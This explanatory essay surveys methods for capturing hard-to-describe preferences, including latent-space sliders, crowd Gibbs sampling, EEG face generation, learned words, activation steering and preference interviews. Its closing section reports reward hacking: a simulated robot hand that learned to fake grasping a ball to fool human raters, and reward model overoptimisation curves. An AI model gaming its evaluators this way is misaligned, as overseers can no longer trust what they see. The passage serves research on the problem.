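We find how far a code lies along a direction by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The smile score was (−1 × 0.8) + (0.5 × 0.6) = −0.5, and adding d raised it to 0.5. If apparent age depends only on the third number, which has not changed, the generator draws the same person at the same age with a smile. A slider sets how much of d to add, and adding half of it would give a score of 0, halfway between the two expressions.

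Trouble starts when two directions overlap. Suppose age instead follows the direction a = (0.6, 0, 0.8). The original face then has an age score of 1 and the smiling face has a score of 1.48, so a person who wanted a smile also gets an older face. Researchers call such directions entangled. The software can remove the overlap, which is 0.48 here:

d − 0.48a = (0.512, 0.6, −0.384)

Adding this new direction leaves age at 1 and raises the smile score by 0.77 instead of 1. But the correction works only for attributes somebody has thought to protect. A person who cares about something around the eyes but can't describe it has no way to tell the software to preserve it.

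### Finding the directions

These directions form during training, and researchers have to look for them afterwards. *GANSpace* (2020) finds them without labels in generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type of image generator that includes StyleGAN. It samples many random codes and finds the direction in which they vary most, then the next such direction at right angles to the first, and so on. A person then moves a picture along each direction to see what changes. This is useful for qualities that nobody has named, because the person can see a quality change before having a word for it.

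The directions with the most variation often mix several attributes. In *GANSpace*, one of the largest turned the head but also changed the person's identity and gender expression. Applying it only to the first few layers of the generator mostly just turned the head. *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization* (Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan, 2023) found that GANSpace's edits looked good but could mix attributes heavily. The researchers separated attributes better by searching for statistically independent directions instead of the ones with the most variation.

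Another approach, InterFaceGAN, starts with attributes that people have already named. *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (2019) found that a trained face generator keeps attributes such as age in particular parts of its latent space, so software can move a face from one part to another without retraining the generator. The method also works on real photographs, once software has found a code that reproduces them. A later paper, *InterFaceGAN* (2020), used it to change expression, age, gender, glasses and head pose, and to repair visible errors in generated faces. People would agree much less on which faces have the right half-smile than on which faces have glasses.

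*Concept Sliders* (2023) lets people define a direction with pictures, and its authors intended this for visual qualities that are hard to put into a prompt. An artist supplies a small set of before-and-after pairs. Training then adds a few adjustable weights to a diffusion model and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. It minimises this error:

error = ‖ε₋(x_A) − ε‖² + ‖ε₊(x_B) − ε‖²

Here x_A is a "before" picture and x_B is its "after" version, both with random noise ε added. ε₋ is the model's estimate of that noise with the new weights at their negative setting, and ε₊ is its estimate with them at their positive setting. A low error means the negative setting suits the "before" pictures and the positive setting suits the "after" ones. Moving between the settings then applies the same change to other pictures. This slider changes the model's weights instead of a picture's code, but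 it feels the same to the user.

*FreeSliders* (2025) explains that the software can switch such a slider on partway through generation, after the overall arrangement has taken shape. *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext* (2026) applies a similar method to scenes with the lights on and off. This method needs very few examples, and reversing the sign of the slider reverses the change.

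If the artist's "after" pictures all happen to be slightly warmer in colour, the slider will probably add warmth too. Making each "after" picture from its "before" picture reduces this risk but takes some skill.

### Searching by eye

A person may not know which direction they want. Six sliders with ten positions each allow a million combinations, too many to try, and the best position for one slider often depends on the others. Yuki Koyama, a computer scientist, and his colleagues developed two methods that have the person judge pictures and use a statistical model to choose which settings to try next.

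In the first, sequential line search, the software draws a straight line between two points in the space of possible designs. The person moves one slider along this line, which may change brightness, contrast and colour at once, and stops at the picture they like best. The model then updates its estimate of what the person likes and proposes a new line.

The second method replaces the line with a grid of pictures. *Efficient Visual Appearance Optimization by Learning from Prior Preferences* (2025) describes how the software builds each grid:

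1. It puts the best design so far in the centre.
2. It puts the most promising untried design at one corner. A design can be promising because the model expects the person to like it or because the model is very unsure about it.
3. It looks at right angles to the line between these two for another promising design, which becomes a second corner.
4. It completes the grid by symmetry and fills it with evenly spaced designs.

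The person picks a favourite, and the process repeats around it. One pick from a grid of 25 pictures can convey up to log₂(25), or about 4.6 bits, compared with at most one bit for a choice between two. It will convey less in practice, because neighbouring pictures look alike.

*Sequential Gallery for Interactive Visual Design Optimization* (2020) reports a preliminary study suggesting that novices could use the grid to enhance photographs effectively. This is encouraging for people like the logo client, though photo editing is relatively easy because engineers had already chosen controls that matter. In a latent space with 512 dimensions, a few dozen picks would leave most directions untried.

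### Gibbs Sampling with People

Many people can also share one search, so that nobody has to find the whole answer or describe it. In *Gibbs Sampling with People*, Harrison, Adolfi and colleagues (2020) asked participants to find, for example, the colour of lavender. The software started from a random colour. One person adjusted only its hue, the next adjusted only the saturation of the result, and a third adjusted only the lightness. The fourth returned to hue, and so on for 30 turns.

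The method assumes that people choose slider positions according to the choice formula that robots use to interpret human signals. Here the reward is u, which measures how well a result fits the goal, and γ replaces β. If the assumption holds, the chain of adjustments eventually visits each colour with a probability proportional to exp(γ · u). It therefore covers the whole range of colours that people accept as lavender and visits the better ones more often. Some inconsistency in people's choices is useful, because it stops the chain from settling on the first decent answer. To concentrate on the best answers, the researchers gave the same slider to several people and passed on the average of their choices.

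They tried the method on four kinds of material:

| Material | Goal | Dimensions | People adjusting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | Match one of eight words, such as "lavender" or "sunset" | 3 | 422, including a rival method |
| Spoken sentences | Sound angry, happy or sad | 7 | 110 |
| Three-note chords | Sound pleasant | 2 | 134 |
| StyleGAN faces | Look trustworthy, fun, serious, intelligent, attractive or youthful | 10 | 293 |

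For colours, the researchers compared the slider method with one in which people chose between two options at a time. New participants rated how well the resulting colours matched the words, and the slider method reached higher ratings sooner, even after accounting for the extra time that a slider takes. Averaging ten people's responses at each turn improved the colours further.

In the main experiment on speech, each participant worked through a whole chain alone, so the method doesn't need a crowd. Listeners rated the finished sentences on a four-point scale, and the intended emotion scored an average of 0.9 points higher than the others. The ten dimensions for faces came from the *GANSpace* method. The chains converged quickly, and after one adjustment of each dimension, raters thought the faces fitted the adjective well.

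The chords are the best evidence about preferences, because the word "pleasant" doesn't specify a particular sound. The sliders could produce any interval, including ones a piano can't play. People still tended to settle on the intervals of Western tuning, and their favourites included the major triad, the most common chord in Western music. Probably few of them could have stated the frequencies they chose. Most participants came from the United States and India, and people elsewhere may have different preferences.

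Each of the other experiments began with a word, so it recovered what people picture when they hear that word. For some words, that picture is a stereotype, and a face that many people accept as "intelligent" is not evidence of who is intelligent. Harrison and colleagues found that StyleGAN's training photographs were already biased, which may have contributed to the large number of white faces in the results.

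### Reading preferences from the brain

In a study published in 2021, the psychologist Michiel Spapé and his colleagues used brain recordings (EEG) instead of sliders. According to the University of Helsinki's *Beauty is in the brain of the beholder*, 30 volunteers wore electrodes on their scalps while they looked at generated faces one at a time and paid attention to the ones they found attractive. Spapé compared the task to swiping on a dating app, except that participants only had to look.

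Wells reports in *Why A.I. knows who you find attractive better than you do* that each participant saw 240 faces, and software learned to identify from the recordings which ones that person found attractive. Each face was a point in the generator's latent space, so the software could combine the points for the attractive faces into a new point and generate a new face from it. Participants later judged these new faces alongside matched controls, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which were which.

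The new faces matched people's preferences with 83% accuracy, according to Wells. New Atlas' *AI learns from brain signals to create personalized attractive faces* reports that people picked the faces made for them 87% of the time. The 83% figure probably also includes how often they passed over the controls.

Some of this success may reflect shared taste. Spapé said in a 2020 interview for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, *Computers Generate Faces Based on Mental Maps*, that the faces generated for men were remarkably similar, while those for women varied much more. A face made for one man might therefore have pleased most of the others. Tech Monitor reports that all the participants came from the Helsinki area, and that the generator, trained on celebrity photographs, produced few people of colour.

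Tuukka Ruotsalo, who led the project, told Wells that EEG is too fuzzy to show whether someone likes a certain lip shape, so it gives only a yes or no to each face. Combining many of these answers in latent space made the personal faces possible. In *Brain Supervised Image Editing* (2022), 30 participants looked for features such as "old" or "smiling", and directions learned from their brain responses edited faces about as well as directions learned from manual labels. Clicking a button would probably work as well as EEG for anyone able to click.

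Brain recordings also raise a privacy problem, because people have much less control over how their brains respond than over what they say or click. *Ethical Governance Strategies for the Responsible Innovation of Neurotechnologies*, a review, reports concerns that collecting brain data bypasses people's usual ability to withhold information. People may also agree to one use without foreseeing others, such as predicting illness, and employers or schools may pressure them to take part. The University of Helsinki suggests that the technique could one day identify stereotypes or implicit bias, which many people would want to keep private.

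The danger is not immediate. Spapé's participants cooperated by concentrating on attractive faces, and he says the research does not reveal what people are "really thinking". *Hyperrealistic neural decoding for reconstructing faces from fMRI activations* uses brain scans to reconstruct faces that people have seen. It says that current methods can't access thoughts against a person's will, but warns that future ones might.

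### Teaching a model a new word

A learned word lets a person ask for the same result again in a different setting, which sliders and searches don't. A text-to-image model turns each word of a prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before it generates an image. Most possible embeddings don't correspond to a word in any language. *An Image is Worth One Word* (2022) introduced textual inversion, which uses some of these as learned words.

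The user supplies a few pictures that share a subject or style. The software creates a placeholder word with its own embedding and adjusts the numbers in that embedding until the word makes the generator produce similar pictures. Nothing else in the generator changes. If the placeholder is "zev", the user can then ask for "a lighthouse in the style of zev" without describing the style. The paper presents the pictures as a help when users can't fully express what they want in natural language. *FreeSliders* describes a related method that adds a slider to set how strongly the new word affects the image.

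If all the examples show the same woman with the same half-smile, the new word will probably mean the woman as well as the smile.

John Hewitt and his colleagues applied the idea to language models in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025). They trained new words to stand for kinds of answer, then used them in ordinary requests. In one test, they asked for answers that combined up to three qualities: short, containing numbers, and likely. The new words worked better than putting examples in the prompt, especially when "likely" was one of the qualities requested.

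The researchers also asked the model what its new words meant. They had trained one word to make the model answer incorrectly, starting from the embedding of "single", which has nothing to do with errors. They asked questions such as what kind of responses this word described, and had a second model summarise the answers. The resulting summary, that the word called for incorrect answers, was correct.

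Training a new word on examples could help with preferences that resist description. A novelist might train a word on passages whose rhythm she likes, ask the model to describe it, and recognise something she had never put into words. She could test the description by giving it to a model that had not learned the word. However, not every question produced a useful description, and a rhythm that people can't describe would be a much harder test than a quality like shortness, which is easy to state.

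### AxBench: steering against asking

People can also steer a language model while it writes by adding a vector to its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer uses to represent the text so far. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with simply asking the model for 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, on two small Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

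The simplest way to find a vector is the difference in means. The software records activations for texts with and without the concept and subtracts one average from the other:

w = average activation with the concept − average activation without it

steered activation = original activation + αw

α sets the strength. For comparison, another language model wrote a prompt telling Gemma to include the concept. A judging model then gave each response up to 2 points for the presence of the concept, relevance to the request and fluency. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them made the whole score zero. The average scores were:

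| Method | Score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| Best fine-tuning method | 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1, a steering method introduced with the benchmark | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 |
| Features from a sparse autoencoder | 0.165 |

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns, without labels, to break activations down into many separate features. Researchers had hoped that these features would work well for steering. With every steering method, stronger steering made the answers less relevant to the request. Prompting's score also rose from about 0.7 on the smaller model to about 1.07 on the larger one, so prompting may work even better on current models.

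The vectors were much better at detecting concepts than at producing them. The difference in means detected whether a text contained a concept with an AUC of .942, slightly above the .929 for asking a language model. So a direction that tracks which drafts a client likes may still make the next draft worse when the software uses it to steer the model.

Later work has narrowed the gap between steering and prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that poor labels partly caused the autoencoder's low score. When they chose and named its features using the tags on online forum posts, steering came close to one of the fine-tuning methods but still fell short of prompting. They also suggest that the comparison favours prompting because developers train these models to follow instructions, and they describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model. *Improved Representation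 Steering for Language Models* (2025) greatly reduced prompting's lead with a preference-based training method. When used to suppress a concept, its steering also resisted attacks that defeated prompts.

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) found in *Steer Like the LLM* that a prompt changes a model's activations strongly at some words and hardly at all at others, whereas most steering methods push equally hard everywhere. They trained a steering method to imitate this uneven pattern. On the parts of AxBench they tested, it outscored prompting by 0.871 to 0.731 on the smaller model and by 1.120 to 1.075 on the larger one, though the smaller model's answers became noticeably less relevant.

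They also showed that steering and prompting can work together. On a test of formatting instructions, adding steering to the prompt raised one model's success rate from 72.5% to 89.8% but slightly reduced its coherence.

Whether steering beats prompting still depends on the test. The steering method in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) beat prompting on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion for all three models tested, but prompting remained ahead on AxBench. AxBench has also drawn criticism. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) notes that its concepts, which come from autoencoder features, are often very fine-grained. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) points out that it checks for side effects only in fluency and in how well the model follows instructions.

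AxBench has a more basic limitation for preferences that resist words, because every concept in it began as a written description. Prompting therefore started with exactly the information that the logo client lacks. Heyman and Vandeputte's method also depends on written descriptions, because it learns from prompts. The benchmark is good evidence that people who can say what they want should usually do so, but it doesn't test what happens when they can't. A better test would derive a vector from texts that a person had accepted and rejected, let the same person write the best prompt they could, and have them judge the results without knowing which method produced each one. The DITTO study did this with writing samples, which did better than the writers' own prompts, but it retrained the model instead of steering it.

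### From one output to training

Most of these methods shape individual outputs and leave the underlying model as it was. They differ in what the person can use again:

| Method | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|
| Search by line or grid | The chosen design, and a record of the choices if the software keeps one |
| Latent direction | A vector that can change other pictures from the same generator |
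| Concept slider | A small set of extra weights that the user can turn up or down |
| Textual inversion or a neologism | The embedding of one new word |
| Activation steering | A vector that affects the text only while the software is adding it |

Concept sliders and new words require training only a small addition to the model. If the user removes it, the model behaves as before. To change the model itself, a developer would have to turn people's choices into training data. When someone picks one picture from a grid of 25, a reward model can treat the choice as 24 comparisons, each between the chosen picture and one of the others. These comparisons contain much less information than 24 separate votes would, because a single pick conveys at most 4.6 bits. The developer could then use the reward model to train a new policy, as with ordinary comparisons. *Efficient Visual Appearance Optimization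 by Learning from Prior Preferences* takes a smaller step in this direction by using earlier preferences to speed up new searches.

Harrison and colleagues advise against using their own method to produce training data, unless the researcher makes clear that the resulting system is for studying human stereotypes. Their concern applies most to words like "trustworthy". If a company trained a hiring system on faces that a crowd had adjusted to look trustworthy, the system would efficiently learn the crowd's prejudices. A music generator trained on chords that listeners had adjusted to sound pleasant would be much less risky, though all its output might sound like Western music.

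## When do words work better than showing?

The steering tests suggest that people who can say what they want should usually just ask for it. But how well an instruction works depends on what the listener already understands. Psychologists have studied this by having one person teach another, either in words or by example.

### Teaching a rule by chat or by example

In *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) paired people online to play a game. Each object in the game was blue or pink, square or triangular, and solid or hollow, and each of the eight kinds was worth either plus one or minus one. The learner had eight seconds to steer a figure around and collect objects without seeing their values. The teacher could see the values but could not play during the round. After each round, the teacher either typed messages to the learner or played the same level while the learner watched.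 After ten rounds, the learner stated the value of each kind of object.

The rules had three levels of difficulty. The simplest rules depended on one feature; for example, all blue objects might be good. Harder rules combined two features, and one teacher described such a rule as "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes". The hardest rules involved all three features.

Among the 208 pairs who finished, learners taught by chat did better than those who watched demonstrations, and their lead grew as the rule got harder. Based on the researchers' statistical model, the odds of a learner valuing an object correctly were about 1.2 times as high with chat for the simplest rule, 2.3 times as high for the middle rule and 3.6 times as high for the hardest. Learners who watched demonstrations also tended to settle on a rule that was too simple, although the evidence for this was weaker. For example,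 if a teacher happened to collect mostly triangles, the learner might conclude that all triangles were good.

A second experiment, with 284 pairs, tested why words had worked. Some teachers saw only the value of each object, without its colour, shape or fill, so they knew which objects were good but not what the good ones had in common. Those who taught by chat had to write messages such as "top left the top 2 are negative", which didn't help on the next screen. Their learners did badly on the middle rule and eventually learned the simple one, but scored fewer points along the way than learners who watched demonstrations.

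Hiding the features made no difference to teachers who demonstrated, because they could pick up a good object without knowing why it was good. Most of them collected the best objects, and 75% of their replays earned the highest possible score.

The logo client is in much the same position as the teachers who saw only values. Anything the client says will amount to a comparison, such as "the third one was better".

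Demonstrations shift work from the teacher to the learner. For the middle rule, teachers found demonstrating easy, but learners struggled to work out what the demonstrations meant. This may be an acceptable trade-off when the learner is a machine that can study thousands of examples, but it is a poor one when there are only a few.

The game probably made language look more effective than it is, because each rule used features with everyday names. Sumers and colleagues point out that teachers of music, dance, cooking and medical procedures demonstrate a great deal, even though their fields have large specialist vocabularies. In the game, the chat went only one way, so learners could not ask what a teacher meant.

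### When teacher and learner see different things

Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020), in *Show or Tell?*, had earlier tried a similar game with 164 pairs and 111 people who played alone. Objects were worth between −10 and 10 points, depending on a combination of shape and colour, and the highest possible total was 186. The average scores were:

| Who played | Average score |
|---|---|
| Alone, with the values visible | 168 |
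| With demonstrations from a teacher who saw only values | 105 |
| With chat from a teacher who saw values, shapes and colours | 100 |
| With demonstrations from a teacher who saw values, shapes and colours | 98 |
| With chat from a teacher who saw only values | 59 |
| Alone, with the values hidden | 59 |

Advice from a teacher who could not see the shapes and colours was worth no more, on average, than having no teacher.

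When teachers could see everything, chat and demonstration led to similar scores, but learners learned different things. Those taught by chat learned that one combination, such as pink circles, was especially valuable. Those who watched demonstrations learned that circles in general were good, which was true but less exact. Many teachers who used chat named the best objects right away and mentioned only later, if at all, that triangles were worthless. The researchers suggest demonstrating the general behaviour first, then using words to correct specific points. The household robot's owner could carry the tea once, then add that empty cups can tilt.

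In *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems*, Yu, Goodman and Mu (2023) asked whether language would keep its advantage without a shared human vocabulary. They trained pairs of neural networks on a game in which a teacher teaches a student which shapes and colours are valuable. Some teachers sent up to ten symbols from a set of 80 that meant nothing at first, so each pair had to develop its own code. Others sent two worked examples. In new situations, students who received examples did better when the game had three colours and three shapes, but students who received symbols did better when it had four to six of each.

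The researchers also limited how much the teacher had seen. When a teacher trained on only 5% of the possible situations, students who learned from its examples did no better than chance, while those who learned from its symbols still did well above chance. In one run, such a teacher used only two different messages, so each had to stand for something general, such as which colours tended to be good.

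The networks and the human teachers were missing different things, which explains the apparent conflict with the human experiments, where language failed when the teacher lacked information. The networks had little experience but could still represent colour and shape, whereas the human teachers who saw only values had no access to those features. The networks also trained together, so teacher and student gradually developed a shared code. Words therefore work only when the speaker can identify the relevant feature and the listener understands the term for it, though the speaker may not need much experience.

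A missing concept on the listener's side may also explain why designers' broad comments did not improve the coding model in the Apple study.

### Stated preferences and hints

Language models know a huge number of concepts, so we might expect them to pick up a preference however a person expresses it. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, tested this with 100 invented users and 1,300 preferences. Each of a user's original preferences appeared in the conversation history in one of four ways:

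- The user states it directly.
- The user states it in passing, while talking about something else.
- The user implies it through a metaphor, a rhetorical question or an emotional remark.
- The user describes experiences over several conversations, and the preference emerges only from all of them together.

For example, a traveller who prefers guesthouses to chain hotels might say so, or might only complain at various times about identical lobbies. After much unrelated conversation, the user asks a relevant question, such as where to stay in Barcelona. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then grades the answer from 1 to 5 on whether it shows awareness of the preference, fits it and is useful. Its grades closely matched those of human judges on a sample of 100 answers.

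GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini did significantly better with both kinds of explicit statement than with either kind of hint. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did significantly better with a direct statement than with any of the other three forms. Two other models showed no consistent difference, perhaps because they rarely used the preferences.

The models' main problem was probably noticing that an old remark in a long history had become relevant, rather than understanding the hints. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite saw only the relevant conversation and a multiple-choice question, it answered correctly about 96% of the time or more, as people did. Adding a one-sentence reminder to recall the user's preferences improved the stronger models' answers.

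Better memory software also helps. In a small follow-up test, one model received the five most relevant passages from the history. Its awareness score was 4.45 when the user had stated the preference directly and 3.70 when the user had only described experiences. With Mem0, a system that summarises and stores what users reveal across conversations, the scores were 4.48 and 4.29, so most of the difference between stating a preference and hinting at it disappeared. Newer models may narrow it further.

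The benchmark provides weaker evidence about preferences that are hard to put into words, because each of its preferences began as a written sentence, which a language model then turned into hints. If models sometimes miss a hint about a preference that fits in one sentence, a preference that nobody can write down is probably even harder for them to infer. For now, users have good reason to state a preference if they can, so it is worth asking whether software can help them put their preferences into words.

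### Questions from a language model

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 interview people about what they wanted, an approach they call generative active task elicitation (GATE). In their illustration, when a user is asked to describe her reading tastes, she mentions science and says she dislikes finance. When the model asks about her hobbies, she adds that she plays tennis and reads a lot about it, which she could have said at the start but didn't think to.

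The study involved 388 people and three tasks: predicting which news articles a person would like to read, when they think stealing a loaf of bread is acceptable, and which strings of text look to them like valid email addresses. Each person spent up to five minutes on one method. Some wrote a description of their preferences. Others answered questions from GPT-4, which were either open-ended, yes-or-no, or about examples it made up. In the news task, two more groups judged real articles. Each combination of task and method had between 19 and 31 people.

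All participants then judged new cases, and GPT-4 predicted their answers from what they had written or said. If GPT-4 gave a 0.8 probability that someone would want to read an article, it scored 0.8 if they did and 0.2 if they didn't. The researchers measured how much this score improved throughout the five minutes, so if two methods reached the same score, the one that got there sooner did better.

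Open-ended questions worked better than written descriptions in the news and email tasks, and about as well in the bread task. In the news task, they also worked better than judgements of real articles. People found answering questions no more demanding than writing a description, and often less demanding. The interviews also generally had higher final scores after five minutes, but the difference was not always statistically significant. Li and colleagues conclude that interviews reach good predictions sooner and then level off, so part of their advantage is speed.

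People also overestimated how completely they had described their preferences. In the news task, they rated their coverage 5.3 out of 7 on average, but 3.9 after seeing the test articles. One person in the email task wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". In that task, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse on average with the written descriptions than with no information.

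An interview can therefore help with preferences that have too many exceptions to list, because the model can suggest cases the person has not considered. It is less clear that an interview helps when someone can't identify what they are responding to. The logo client, for example, could answer many questions without mentioning the relevant curve.

### Turning a vague word into a measurement

Sometimes a person has a word for what they want, but it could mean many things. *Let Me Clarify* (Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) calls qualities such as "originality" soft attributes. An essay might be original in its ideas, style or structure, and a score for originality doesn't show which of these it measures.

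The researchers first checked whether people recognise this kind of vagueness. They asked 62 people to interpret and rate 50 descriptions of school essays, ranging from "an essay should include an introduction, a body, and a conclusion" to "the ideas should be well argued". The softer people rated a description, the more their interpretations of it varied (correlation 0.73).

They then built a system called AttriFy that estimates softness automatically. A language model writes ten ways a reader could check for the quality, and the software scores how much the ten differ in meaning, from 0 to 100. If the score is 65 or above, the system asks the user to clarify. If it is lower, the system writes a short program to measure the quality and explains to the user how the program works. For scores between 30 and 65, it then asks a further question.

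For example, a teacher might want essays to "take a clear stance", which the researchers score at 58. AttriFy might propose a program that looks for a thesis sentence in the first paragraph, then prompt the teacher to say whether the essay must keep the same position throughout.

In a test, 32 people each spent 15 minutes with AttriFy and 15 minutes with an ordinary chat interface that could write the same kinds of program. Their ratings of the two did not differ significantly, either for how well they could express what they meant or for how much effort it took. Twelve preferred AttriFy, 16 preferred ordinary chat and four had no preference, but most people chose whichever they had used second.

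More conversation did not reliably make the description of a quality more precise. From one answer to the next on the same topic, the softness score rose 46% of the time and fell 48% of the time. One participant explained that strong reasoning required empirical evidence, credible sources and properly integrated findings. Each addition made the idea clearer to a human reader, but the score rose from 39 to 62 because each also raised new questions about how to measure the idea.

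Some people found the questions helpful. One said the ordinary chat had broken "voice" down into parts such as sensory details and vulnerability, and "it finally clicked for me". But the same person complained that AttriFy kept returning to facts and structure, "which isn't how I know a piece is honest". Another felt the system had a "fundamental absence of taste".

Part of the trouble is that AttriFy turns every quality into a program. About 63% of the programs relied on fixed word lists, and another 26% on surface statistics. Spangher and colleagues found that programs captured much less of people's taste in humour than criteria applied by a language model did. A system that helped people write criteria for a language model to apply might therefore lose less of what they meant.

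### Descriptions that people can edit

Another approach starts with choices and uses words to check what a model has learned from them. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) had a language model list reasons for choosing either option in many pairs, such as two films. The language model condensed these reasons into ten named dimensions, including emotional depth and intensity of action. The software then found a direction for each dimension in the space of numbers that represents the films, much as researchers find a direction for smiling in a face generator.

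The person makes an ordinary choice between two films. The system picks the three dimensions on which the films differ most and shows what it would infer from the choice, such as that the person loves emotional depth. One group of participants could keep or remove each inference, and another could move each one along a five-step scale from "skip" to "love". A third group made choices without seeing any inferences.

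The system finds the weights θ, one for each dimension, that minimise:

misfit to the choices + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²

The first term is large when the weights fail to predict what the person chose. The second discourages extreme weights. In the third, θ̄ holds the weights that the person's edits suggest, and μ sets how strongly the edits count. If μ is 0, the system learns from the choices alone.

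The researchers tested this on 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose films, with 20 choices each. They measured how well the weights predicted choices that the system had not learned from. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

| Change | Dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Using the ten named dimensions instead of ten random directions | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Also letting people keep or remove statements | +4.5 | −0.7 (not significant) |
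| Also letting people adjust statements on a scale | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The largest gain came before anyone had edited anything, but it may not be due to words. The researchers also tried the ten directions along which the options varied most, which have no names. These predicted film choices about as well as the named dimensions did, and dilemma choices somewhat less well. Names are useful mainly because they let people read the result and object to it.

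Edits helped most when the system had seen only a few choices, and their advantage faded as it saw more, so they are best suited to new users. They also can't add a dimension that the language model left out. For example, a person who chooses films by colour palette would see statements about action and emotion, and could remove them all without being able to say what was missing.

### Comparative phrases

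A person may not know how far a robot should stay from a stove, but can easily see when it is too close. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) use phrases such as "move farther from the stove" to teach a robot. The person has to say what should change and in which direction, but doesn't have to describe the ideal path.

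The robot first has to learn what such phrases mean. The researchers collected pairs of paths, each with a phrase describing how the second differed from the first. They trained one network to turn a path into a list of numbers, φ, and another to turn a phrase into a list of the same length, ψ. Training brings ψ close to the difference between the two paths. The robot can then represent an improved path by adding the phrase to the path it has just shown:

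φ_improved = φ_shown + ψ

The same arithmetic can add a smile to a face, but here the person chooses the direction by speaking. The robot records the improved path as preferred over the original and uses that comparison to train a reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula.

It also learns from what the person did not say. Someone who mentions the stove could have asked for more speed or a lower arm instead, so distance from the stove probably matters most at that moment. The training therefore also assumes that the improved path is better than the paths other phrases would have produced. Choosing one of 12 possible phrases could convey up to log₂(12), or about 3.6 bits, compared with at most one bit for choosing between two paths.

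In two simulated environments, the networks matched new phrases to differences between new paths with about 85% and 83% accuracy. In a study with people and a real robot, users' ratings were 23.9% higher on average with comparative phrases than with ordinary comparisons. The method was also 11.3% more time-efficient, partly because the person has to watch only one path before responding, not two.

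Comparative phrases suit many of the preferences in earlier sections. Someone looking at a generated portrait might not be able to describe the right half-smile but could say "less smug". This works only if the generator has learned what makes a smile look smug. The robot in the study likewise depended on its training examples, whose phrases described particular features of movement. Asking it to move "less nervously" would have worked only if its language model could connect the phrase to something it had learned.

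### Whose description is it?

A system that helps people put their preferences into words may lead them to accept a neat description of preferences they do not hold. People readily defend choices they did not make, and giving reasons can change what novices choose. A language model adds to the risk because it can supply a fluent explanation before the person has thought of one.

The GATE study offers some reassurance. Li and colleagues compared the final judgements of people whom GPT-4 had interviewed with those of people who had only written a description of their preferences, and found no sign that the interviews had shifted them. But they compared the share of each group that answered yes to each question, so they could have missed individual changes that cancelled out. Both groups had also just put their preferences into words, which could have distorted their judgements in the same way.

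The film experiment is more worrying because people who could keep or remove statements clearly preferred the resulting summary of their tastes to one based on their choices alone, even though their edits had not improved its predictions. They also rated the edited model's predictions as more accurate. This does not prove that they accepted false descriptions, because Wojtowicz and colleagues measured accuracy with settings tuned afterwards, while participants saw summaries that used the original settings. People may also have liked the summary because it repeated statements they had just approved. Either way, a user's approval is weak evidence that a description is accurate.

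The programs in the AttriFy study suggest the same. Participants accepted about 90% of them with both systems. When Holter and colleagues later ran the programs on 200 essays, 38% of the programs returned zero for more than half of the essays. A zero can be correct, since many essays may lack the quality being measured. But the researchers also noticed that some programs did not measure what people had said they wanted, although they did not establish how common this was. Half the participants reported no mismatch that they needed to correct.

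But a description that someone writes without help may also be wrong, as the person who accepted the ".edu" address found. A good interview could correct such mistakes by presenting cases that the description gets wrong. A proposed description is more likely to be right if people test it against examples instead of just judging whether it sounds right.

Developers could check this by recording some choices before the conversation and more a few weeks later. A description that predicts both sets has probably captured a lasting preference. If it predicts only the choices made right after the conversation, the conversation probably changed people's preferences temporarily, as writing about the posters did.

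## How are these signals gamed, and are written criteria safer?

A model trained on human approval can learn to exploit people's mistakes. In 2017, an OpenAI blog post about the experiments by Christiano and colleagues showed a simulated robot hand being trained to grasp a ball. People watched clips filmed from one camera and voted for the better attempt. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to hold the ball. The researchers then added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

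In this case the reward model accurately learned the voters' mistake. A reward model can also learn the wrong preferences from sound votes. Either error can lead to reward hacking during training. Researchers can measure a reward model's errors precisely if they replace the voters with a program whose preferences they know.

### The over-optimisation curve

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true quality of an answer. They trained other, mostly much smaller, reward models on 100,000 pairs of answers that it had labelled. They then optimised a language model's answers against one of these trained models and checked how the original reward model scored the results. Both scores rose at first, but later the original model's score fell while the trained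 model's score kept rising.

The researchers measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the new policy and the old one. KL divergence measures how much the policy's probabilities have changed. It is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the new policy's answers. The simplest way to optimise is to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest learned score, which gives:

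d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n)

true gain = d(α − βd)

Here α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly errors in the learned score pull it back down. (This β has nothing to do with the rationality parameter in the choice formula.) Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25, which are round numbers for illustration. With 148 answers, d is √(5.00 − 0.99) ≈ 2, and the true gain is 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1. That is the top of the curve:

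| Answers generated | d | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3.00 | 0.75 |

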